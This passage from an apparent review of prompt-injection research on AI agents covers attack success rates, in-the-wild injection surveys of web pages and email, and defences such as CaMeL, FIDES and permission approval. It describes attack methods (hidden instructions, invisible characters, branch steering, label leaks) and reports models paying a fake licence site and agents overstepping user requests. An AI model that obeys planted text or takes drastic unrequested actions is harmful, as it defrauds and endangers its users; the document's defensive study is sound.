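Real attempts are not independent, partly because some agents and tasks are much easier to attack than others. If researchers test 100 agents and find an average success rate of 1 percent, every agent might have a 1 percent chance of obeying each planted text. In that case, about 63 of the agents will have obeyed at least once after 100 attempts on each. But if one agent always obeys and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1 percent, and only one agent will have obeyed after the same number of attempts. Whenever vulnerability varies in this way, applying the formula to the average rate overstates how many agents will eventually obey.

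Published results show the same pattern. The next table compares the formula's prediction with what testers observed. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the Fable figures from Anthropic. The Fable 5.1 figures are for the earlier Shade attacker. Because the rows come from different tests, only the last two columns within each row can be compared.

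| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5, computer use | 2.5% | 200 | 99% | 43% (6 of 14 scenarios) |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78% (31 of 40 scenarios) |

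The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred or more. In nine of Fable 5.1's 40 coding scenarios, 200 attempts all failed. The stronger attacker later succeeded in all but two of the 40, including at least seven of those nine.

Attackers who learn from their failures may be able to do so in private. Anyone can buy access to the same model, practise until a text works, and then send only that text, so the failed attempts never reach the victim's defences. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can also send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. If the recipients all use the same agent with similar settings, the results will be similar too, so the attacker might compromise hundreds of agents or none. A success rate of 1 percent averaged over many different texts does not mean that any given text will compromise ten of the thousand.

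Treating repeated trials as independent can also make a score of zero look more reassuring than it is. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's "auto mode", which replaces requests for the user's approval with automatic checks. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. If those 720 trials were independent, the true success rate for such attacks could still be as high as 0.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, there were in effect only 72 trials, and the upper limit rises to about 4 percent.

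Neither limit applies to other kinds of attack. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, then designed a targeted attack on auto mode and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 percent of a small number of attempts. The small sample makes this rate imprecise, but even a few successes show that the earlier result of zero did not hold for every attack.

### From a success rate to a risk

All of these rates apply only when an agent encounters an attack. Anthropic, for instance, chose its browser scenarios so that the model would always encounter the planted text. In ordinary use, someone must first want to attack, choose a target and put text where the agent will read it. Contestants attack because the organisers invited them to, and they lose nothing by failing. A criminal has to expect some profit and may prefer an ordinary phishing email if it is cheaper. An experiment cannot measure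 these choices, so a 5 percent success rate does not mean that 5 percent of agents, or of emails, will cause harm.

Experiments also fix the agent's privileges in advance. The agent in AgentDojo's bank can transfer money because the attack would otherwise have no goal. A real customer's agent may only be able to read statements, or it may have access to the company's entire file store, and few published tests record which arrangement is common. The benchmarks tend to count every success equally, whether the agent deleted an unimportant file or emptied an account. Anthropic, however, says that all the successful browser attacks on its models were in low-severity scenarios. Engineers can also limit the damage outside the model. CaMeL, for example, restricts what an agent can do even after untrusted text has misled the model. An attack success rate measured on the model alone does not reflect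 this protection.

The planted texts add further uncertainty because researchers, contestants or automated attackers wrote most of them to meet goals set by the organisers. Real attackers may be less skilled than Gray Swan's software, or may know things about their victims that no contestant could. Some researchers have begun to test agents on injections collected from real web pages, in one case over 5,200 trials. These tests at least use text that somebody chose to publish instead of an experimenter's idea of an attack.

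## What has been found on the web and in email

The 5,200 trials with injections from real web pages were the last step in a much larger search. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied how often people publish injections, who publishes them and why. They found that injections are rare, usually crude, and more often written by website owners who object to AI scrapers than by thieves.

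### Searching 1.2 billion pages

The researchers used a program to search every page in about half of the October 2025 collection of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The program looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The team had collected phrases from earlier research and incident reports, then made variants by swapping in other verbs and nouns. They also looked for such phrases through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet.

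The searches produced 31,206 matches, but about half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped matches with the same wording and placement, inspected representative pages, and checked unresolved cases individually. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an automated reader. The exception was HTTP headers, the technical lines a server sends before the page, where they accepted every match because such phrases have no ordinary reason to be there. This left 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages. About half of these injections were in headers, so the manual checking applied only to the other half.

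Only the Common Crawl results indicate how common injections are, since the other two searches returned only matches. In Common Crawl, the team confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, which seems strong for a rate this low, even though the rate is a minimum.

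The texts were also repetitive, with 54 of the 363 templates accounting for 95 percent of cases. The most common, with 3,504 copies, was an instruction for the model to return random numbers. Another appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to just two hosts, so the number of injections partly reflects how many pages a few sites have. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an injection.

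### Who plants the text, and why

Site operators were responsible for 81 percent of the injections in the Common Crawl data. Another 18 percent were in material such as job advertisements on somebody else's platform, and fewer than 2 percent were in user comments. About 70 percent of the confirmed injections were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, and styling hid many of the others. When the researchers loaded the pages in January 2026, only 236 injections were visible on screen. Someone who wants to address a machine has no reason to show the message to human visitors, so hiding it isn't necessarily a sign of malice.

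The researchers sorted the injections by apparent purpose, and could count one injection under several.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by demanding nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 | 139 |
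| Obtaining secrets | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and protection as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts in the study must have had injections of both kinds. A site owner who tells a scraper to produce nonsense is probably trying to spoil the scraper's data.

Injections meant to detect bots ask for something that only a machine would do. One job advertisement, for example, told AI systems to begin any application with a phrase that would identify them. The more worrying purposes were much rarer. Few injections tried to obtain secrets, and one that did also asked for a limerick about cheese. Destructive commands, such as an order to delete files, appeared in 157 injections, and 48 promoted a job candidate to screening software.

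It can be hard to tell whether an instruction to an AI agent is hostile. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, opens its article on web injections with a notice telling AI agents to treat the quoted attacks as educational and not to follow them. The notice is also untrusted text written to direct an agent, but it is meant to protect the agent's user.

### Which models obeyed

The researchers took 100 different injections, each from a different page, and asked 13 models to summarize the pages. Every model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML, the raw response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. The researchers then read all 5,200 answers.

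| Form of the page | Model obeyed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Altogether the models obeyed 81 times, or in 1.6 percent of trials. The highest rate was 8 percent, for the three smallest models reading plain text, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 percent for the other groups of models on plain text.

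Khodayari and colleagues think page structure helps because the code shows the model that an instruction was hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence. Failed responses explain little of the difference. Many of the longer HTML and raw versions did not fit in the smaller models' context windows, so those models could not answer and therefore could not obey, but leaving out the failures raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4 percent. Plain text also omits the headers, so injections in them could not have reached the model in that form. The plain-text rate of 3.9 percent may therefore be too low for instructions that a model actually receives.

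The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Mini, followed the injected instruction in 5 of 800 trials and pointed it out in about a quarter of the 800. In six trials across the study, a model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These models had no tools, so the trials do not show whether the same text would have made an agent send a file or spend money.

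Among a million pages chosen at random from the archive, about eight would contain an injection that the search could recognise. At the study's compliance rate of 1.6 percent, an agent would follow one injection for roughly every eight million pages it read. Real agents don't choose pages at random, so the true rate could be lower or higher. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, but an attacker can try to draw agents to a page.

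### What a keyword search misses

According to the study, 99 percent of the injections contained an explicit instruction for the model to abandon its task. This figure is nearly circular because the researchers had searched for phrases that give this instruction.

Suppose a page instead stated, in ordinary business language, that the accounts department had already approved a supplier's new bank details. An agent paying that supplier might act on the statement, but the search would miss it because it contains no suspicious phrase. OpenAI reports that the most effective recent attacks resemble plausible work emails, which suggests that a phrase search is likely to miss the most dangerous texts. It also misses instructions in images, most instructions in languages other than English, and anything behind a login. A hostile server could also recognise AI agents and send the injection only to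 them, while giving the archive a harmless copy.

Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound and say the number of unseen injections is an open question. They considered having a model read every page, but this would have cost too much for a billion pages, and injections might have fooled the model.

In April 2026, Google published a similar search of several monthly versions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. This search also began with known phrases, so it could also miss injections that were worded differently. Gemini then judged whether the text was out of place on the page, and people checked the results. Google found pranks, attempts to influence AI search results, and deterrents, including one that sent AI systems to a page that never finished loading. A few injections tried to steal data or delete files, but most of those looked like experiments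 by individual website owners. Google saw no significant use of the data theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

Google also reported that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

### Web pages that asked agents for money

Some web injections are plainly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a July 2026 report by the security company Zscaler, describes a site that posed as documentation for programming software. Its operators had filled it with keywords so that programming agents looking for help might find it in search results. They also hid instructions on the page for the agent to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, payable by card or cryptocurrency. The key was fake. Human programmers who visited the page saw the same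 offer. Zscaler found ten GitHub projects, apparently by the same attacker, that linked to similar sites.

The payments received by the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet were larger than the sum the site requested, so they may have come from earlier schemes. Amit Banker of Zscaler told the trade publication SC Media that the low price may have been deliberate, because a few dollars would probably not trigger a fraud alert or exceed an agent's spending limit.

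Zscaler then built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and sent it to the site in a sandbox with no real money. Four of the 26 models it tried made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contained hidden text telling models to treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models accepted it when they could also see the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone. Comparing sources helped here, as it would help a person, and did not depend on separating instructions from data.

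Zscaler describes these results as "measurable real-world impact". The sites were real, but the victims were simulated.

### Emails written for a machine as well as a person

Researchers can't crawl private mail, so most of the evidence about email comes from companies that filter it. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) reported in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the injections seen by their employer, the email security company Sublime Security, were meant to trick AI scanners into classifying a message as harmless. The fraud still targeted the person who would read the message.

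Criminals were trying prompt injection by email by 2025. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2025) describes phishing emails with hidden text that was possibly meant for AI security tools. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* covers a clearer case from September of that year, a fake Booking.com invoice containing a hidden instruction for a language model to classify the message as benign. Some messages contain no instruction. In one example from Sublime Security, the attacker added text from a harmless newsletter, apparently hoping it would outweigh the signs of fraud.

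There is little evidence on how often these tricks succeed. A researcher named Wescott told IT Brew about "a few dozen" such cases in one week, and added, "We did not see it work". Sublime's scanner caught the phishing campaign that Scholten and Filar describe, but a filtering company mostly learns about the messages it catches.

In October 2026, two companies described emails that addressed assistants too. Mascellino reported on a phishing campaign researched by the security company Barracuda, which did not say how widespread it was. The message looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. It had a password-protected attachment, which mail filters have difficulty inspecting. If the recipient ignored the attachment, hidden text in the message could make their assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Barracuda also described an invoice email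 whose hidden text told the assistant to add a false priority task to change a supplier's payment details.

Sublime Security saw the other campaign on 22 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that the messages went mainly to financial controllers and contained invoices for about $88,000 from a company the attackers were impersonating. The messages appeared to come from the chief executive or a founder of the recipient's own company, included an invented earlier conversation, and offered a short-lived 10 percent discount. Invisible text contained a further instruction for any agent that summarized or acted on the mail. Sublime Security's product page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, lists its report on the campaign under 26 October. Even if no agent had read the mail, it could still have succeeded as ordinary invoice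 fraud.

In the largest measurement of email, Microsoft (2026) searched for a type of invisible character that prompt injection researchers had used to hide instructions from people. At first the search mostly found harmless messages, including researchers' tests of the technique and messages containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. On 9 February 2026, matches jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million.

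Microsoft examined a sample of these messages and found no instructions to assistants. Spammers were using the characters to break up words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them in mass mailings about business loans. They had apparently borrowed the technique after AI security research made it famous. Mail from these finance-themed senders made up about 96 percent of the matches, and Microsoft's other protections flagged more than 99 percent of the messages.

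This is good evidence that hidden instructions of this type were uncommon in early 2026, at least in the mail Microsoft examined. It does not cover instructions hidden in other ways or written openly in a message. It may also be out of date, since the attackers in October's invoice fraud used the same type of character to hide a real instruction.

### Attempts, obedience and losses

Reports of prompt injection often fail to distinguish between three findings: that someone planted instructions in text, that an agent followed them, and that this caused a loss.

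| Case | Attempt seen | Agent obeyed | Loss confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injections in the web study | 15,387 | 1.6% of laboratory trials | Not studied |
| Licence key site | Yes | 4 of 26 models, in a sandbox | None reported |
| Imitation of DeBank | Yes | 2 of 26 models, in a sandbox | None reported |
| Phishing with a locked attachment | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| $88,000 invoice fraud | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

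Secondhand accounts can report an attempted attack as an actual loss. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that the campaigns Zscaler found resulted in "financial losses", but Zscaler reported none. The database labels the summary as AI-generated. Someone counting incidents from it would record victims whom nobody has identified.

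A real loss could go unrecorded. A company might never notice that its agent had spent $3 on a useless key. It would notice losing $88,000 to a false invoice, but it might not learn whether hidden text had influenced an assistant or the invoice had convinced an employee.

### Why the field looks milder than the laboratory

Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, whereas text from real web pages succeeded in 1.6 percent of Khodayari and colleagues' trials. Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted, since Khodayari and colleagues ran each text only once per model and page format.

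The field attempts were also crude. The small models in the web study are not known for their security, yet even on plain text they failed to obey about 92 percent of the time. So stronger models can't be the main reason for the low rate, although some small models may have been unable to follow the instructions. A direct test would give the same agents the same tasks and tools, and compare texts from real pages with texts refined by skilled attackers. Khodayari and colleagues have published the strings they collected, so other researchers could run this test.

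Better models probably account for some of the difference. In Zscaler's test, 22 of 26 models did not pay, and in the web study the closed models obeyed less often than the small ones. Researchers would need to run the same texts on successive versions of the same models to measure this effect.

Attackers may also have had little reason to try harder. Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments for nearly $50,000. One employee who paid would earn the attackers about as much as 16,000 agents each buying a $3 key. This may also be why attackers prefer fooling scanners, since getting past one lets them reach people who can approve large payments. Google likewise argues that injections used to be difficult and unreliable, but expects more of them as agents become more capable and attackers automate their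 work. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

If incentives are the main limit on attacks, attackers should make more attempts as more agents gain the ability to make payments, and should concentrate on those agents. Checking this would require regular counts of deployed agents and their privileges, and regular counts of attempts using the same search method each time. The 32 percent increase Google reported over three months is consistent with the prediction, but does not show which agents the attackers were targeting.

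Poor detection is the most troubling explanation, because more of the same data would not reveal it. Every web search described here started from known phrases. Researchers could estimate what such a search misses by reading a random sample of pages in full, but injections are so rare that the sample would have to be very large or come from places where attacks are likely. They could also visit each site twice, once as an ordinary browser and once as an AI agent, and compare what the servers send. For email, they could plant harmless test instructions in unfamiliar wording and count how many the filters catch.

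None of these measurements would show how often agents obey instructions in the text they read during ordinary use. To find out, the companies that run assistants would have to examine a random sample of sessions in which an agent read outside text. They would record how often the text contained an instruction, how often it led to an action the user had not requested, and what harm resulted. The sample must include sessions that no filter flagged, because otherwise it would leave out the attacks that worked best.

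## Tests of systems built on the assumption that the model will be misled

Adaptive attackers have beaten most of the published defences that researchers tested against them, so some engineers now assume that text will eventually mislead the model. They design the surrounding software so that a misled model can do little harm.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think a system might meet this standard even if its model stays vulnerable. Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, because a rule in code gives the same result however an attacker words the message.

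### Dropping to the sender's privileges

David C recommends a simple version of this idea, which came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

Suppose an assistant can search the user's mail, open company files and send messages in the user's name. A stranger can only send the user an email, so once the assistant has read the stranger's email, the software withdraws all three tools. The assistant may still write a summary for the user, since the stranger could have written to the user too. If the email comes from a colleague who can open certain shared files, the assistant can keep its access to those files. If it reads both emails in one context, it should keep only the privileges that both senders have, which here are the stranger's.

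If the assistant opened the payroll file before it read the stranger's email, withdrawing the file tool is too late, because the payroll data is already in the context. The software must then close every route out of that context except the answer to the user. It must also check the answer, because EchoLeak sent data out through an image in an assistant's answer.

The rule interferes little when the user wants a summary, but it prevents automatic replies, because the assistant may not send anything in the user's name after reading a stranger's question. Either a person must send the reply, or the part of the system that reads must be separate from the part that acts.

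### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Willison proposed such a separation in 2023, using two models. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, builds on this design. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and tells him about a meeting at 3 pm.

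1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. From these alone it writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the channel and stores the messages in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model and asks for an email address in a fixed format.
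4. The interpreter labels the address with the sources it came from and the people who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits these labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

This is close to a parameterised query, because the program is complete before any outside text arrives. A hostile message in the channel can't add a step, but it can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's, so that the program sends the message to the attacker. The labels and policies exist for this case. A policy can refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source, but it would also block the task when there is no attack, since Bob's real address came from the same channel.

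In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the design with five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5. They adapted AgentDojo so that several agents shared each task, gave every agent its own CaMeL protection, and left out the policies to measure the effect of the separation alone. Across 949 attacks per model, the attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent with CaMeL. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1 to 0.5 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6 to 0.4 percent). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test couldn't show any benefit for that model, though stronger attacks might have.

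The protection made agents less capable. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policies halved its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### Where CaMeL leaks

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, attacks on CaMeL succeeded only when one agent handed work to another. In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction, and a coordinating agent has the results summarized. Both treat the database contents as data. But the coordinator then includes the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole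 request as its user's instructions, so its planner reads the attacker's text and adds an email to an outside address, even though every agent has followed CaMeL's rules.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving the agents two channels, one for instructions and one for values, and an interpreter that rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded after that. On the professional tasks, the completion rate fell by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models.

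Labels can also go wrong inside a single agent. In simplified form, one leak Garby and colleagues found starts with a program that has a public note saying a customer is rich. The program changes the note only if the customer's secret balance is low. If the balance is high, the note stays unchanged and keeps its public label, even though it now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email or not depending on the note, and CaMeL won't block it. They found a second leak in the loop that reruns failed programs, which the label tracking doesn't cover. An attacker who could repeat an attempt freely could use this leak to extract a whole secret, one bit at a time.

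Their alternative, LLMbda, is a small programming language in which every operation carries labels forward. A machine-checked proof covers every program in the language, including programs a model writes while the agent is running. It guarantees that secret data can't affect public output, except by affecting whether a program finishes, and that untrusted data can't affect trusted results unless the developer explicitly allows it. The proof doesn't establish that the labels themselves are right. On the banking tasks, an agent built this way completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

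CaMeLoT addresses a different weakness, which is that CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant step, so a plan that will break the policy may run for a long time first. Nikolaou and colleagues check all the paths through a program before it starts. A company's security centre, for instance, might require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If some path breaks this rule, the checker returns that path and the planner tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

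Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because the planner can't predict what the next page will contain. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents by having the planner write a program with a branch for each expected situation. An attacker can then steer the program down a branch they prefer without planting an instruction, which the paper calls branch steering. For example, a fake button can cause the quarantined model to misreport what is on the screen, and the program then takes the wrong branch.

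*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tests such attacks on 101 tasks. They succeeded 94.4 percent of the time against ordinary agents and 89.5 percent against agents with separate planning and reading models, so the separation hardly helped. The team's own design, COBRA, also fixes in advance which destinations and values each branch may use. It reduced the attack success rate to zero and retained 97 percent utility without attacks. The same team wrote the test and the defence, so outside attackers may find cases the team did not anticipate.

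### Microsoft's labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft design that relies on labels more than on a fixed plan. Information-flow control is an older technique that labels each piece of data and works out the label of everything derived from it. FIDES uses two kinds of label. One marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. The other lists who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, the permitted readers of a text that draws on both are

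{Ann, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dan} = {Ben, Cara}

Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The second allows information to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. Developers can relax the first policy for particular tools, for example by requiring that the recipient of a message be trusted but allowing untrusted text in the body.

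CaMeL's planner writes the whole program in advance, whereas the FIDES planner works step by step and can see trusted results. When a tool returns something untrusted, the FIDES planner receives only the name of the variable that holds it. It may open the variable, but the whole context then becomes untrusted and the policies restrict what the agent can do after that, which in effect implements the privilege-drop rule in software.

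The planner can often act on a yes-or-no answer without reading any untrusted text. For example, a user might ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting it finds to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and can answer the planner only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and names, which go into the calendar without the planner seeing them. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer or invent a meeting, but can't use a yes or no to pass the planner an instruction such as forwarding the inbox.

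Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their own count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's scorer counted three successes with the policies on, which the researchers examined and rejected. The ordinary agent also stopped every attack under the same policies, so the policies provided the security. FIDES's variables and limited questions let the agent finish more of its work under those policies.

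The zero depends on correct labels. The researchers knew which fields the AgentDojo attacks used and marked them all as untrusted, but a company has to guess which fields a stranger can write in. The Gemini attacks show how easily someone might overlook the title of a calendar invitation. FIDES also blocks only direct flows of data, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer a little about what it has read. Costa and colleagues accepted this because the stricter alternative would practically forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading anything secret.

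### Narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs, two of which are Willison's pair of models and CaMeL's generated program. The most restrictive of the others is an agent that only selects from a fixed list of actions. A customer service bot, for example, can send a link to the last order or open the password settings, but it never receives the results of its actions, so text in an order record can't influence it.

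A more flexible agent fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything. If asked to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a third step, but it can change the email's text.

A system that processes many documents can give each one to a separate model that has no dangerous tools. If the user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounts department, each model reports only whether its file is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file included, as they could by submitting a false invoice, but the file can't cause the agent to send others. The remaining design protects against hostile users by deleting the user's request from the context once the agent has turned it into, for example, a database query. A car buyer's demand for a huge discount then can't influence the quotation.

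### Three capabilities that should not meet

These designs are for developers. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that they don't help people who connect tools from different suppliers to an agent on their own. He advises these users never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. EchoLeak needed all three, as did the theft of a programmer's private projects through a public bug report. It is easy to create the combination by accident, because an email tool alone can supply all three.

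Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to damage. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change things or communicate with the outside

An agent that needs all three must not work unsupervised. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that a spam message could trick into stealing the user's private data. Its developers could let it read only mail from trusted senders, run it without real private data, or have a person check each message before it goes to an unfamiliar recipient. An agent that can't send information out avoids Willison's combination, but it might still obey an email telling it to delete the user's files. Meta's rule covers that case because deleting files changes private data.

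Both rules are easy to apply because they require only a list of the agent's tools. However, an agent that forwards the canteen menu breaks them just as much as one that forwards the payroll, whereas a system with labels can distinguish the two cases.

| Design | What it prevents | What untrusted text may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege drop | Actions the writer of the text could not take | Falsify the answer to the user |
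| Willison's three capabilities | Theft of private data | Delete or alter things |
| Meta's rule | Serious harm by an unsupervised agent | Falsify answers, or mislead the person supervising |
| Fixed list of tool calls | New or different steps | Alter what passes between the steps |
| CaMeL with policies | New steps, and forbidden uses of labelled values | Steer between planned branches, and exploit gaps in the labels |
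| FIDES | Consequential actions based on untrusted text, and direct leaks | Falsify summaries, and leak hints through the choice of tools |
| LLMbda | Direct and indirect flows that the labels forbid | Falsify permitted content |

These guarantees hold even if the model fails to recognise an attack, but they require people to classify tools and data correctly. Most of the designs also rely on human approval when an action the user wants would break a rule.

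### Whether people read what they approve

Approval works only if people look at what they are approving. Claude Code originally asked before running commands or changing files, and users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97 percent. Neither number proves that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

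An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one routine request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and might have been more careful on their own computers. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

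Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and the company has since made it the default for most customers. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but no outside text, so instructions on a hostile web page can't reach it directly. In an earlier test, however, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, often because it treated a vague request as permission for a drastic step. Anthropic had a product to promote, and Rehberger's attack showed that an adaptive attacker can get past the whole system. The company advised against replacing careful human review with the reviewer on critical systems.

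Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the user's request, though no attacker was involved. One group approved every action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

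The standing rules worked worst, blocking 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for each action and 14.5 points less than the automatic reviewer. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they usually approved when the agent asked. People approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group.

In Yan's study, people who approved each action did slightly better than the automatic reviewer, the reverse of Anthropic's result. One likely reason is that they faced 18 requests about everyday matters, whereas a programmer may face hundreds of technical commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one participant who clicked through repeated requests without looking closely and another who sometimes turned them off. Others preferred to confine the agent to a particular folder,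 which requires one decision instead of many.

Asking users for approval less often, and about larger decisions, may help. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may often reject a plan because it is poor work rather than dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. A design like CaMeL produces a complete plan before acting, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that such plans could make human checks more effective.

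### Restricted modes

Some products now let users give up features for protection. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for organisations in February, and the company extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so no request leaves OpenAI's network for an attacker to receive. It also limits or turns off pictures in answers, file downloads, live connections to other services, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself.

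Lockdown Mode removes the third of Willison's capabilities, and Willison (2026) wrote that it "looks really good to me". Its protection doesn't depend on the model, but administrators can allow particular apps, and each one may give data a new way to leave. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, which is meant for people such as executives and security staff. Like Apple's mode of the same name, it protects only people who choose to turn it on.

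### The cost in usefulness

People want agents largely for jobs they can't specify in advance. A user who tells an agent to deal with whatever the team has asked for wants it to read messages and act on them, which most of these designs prevent. Costa and colleagues' results with GPT-4o show how much this can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

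| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
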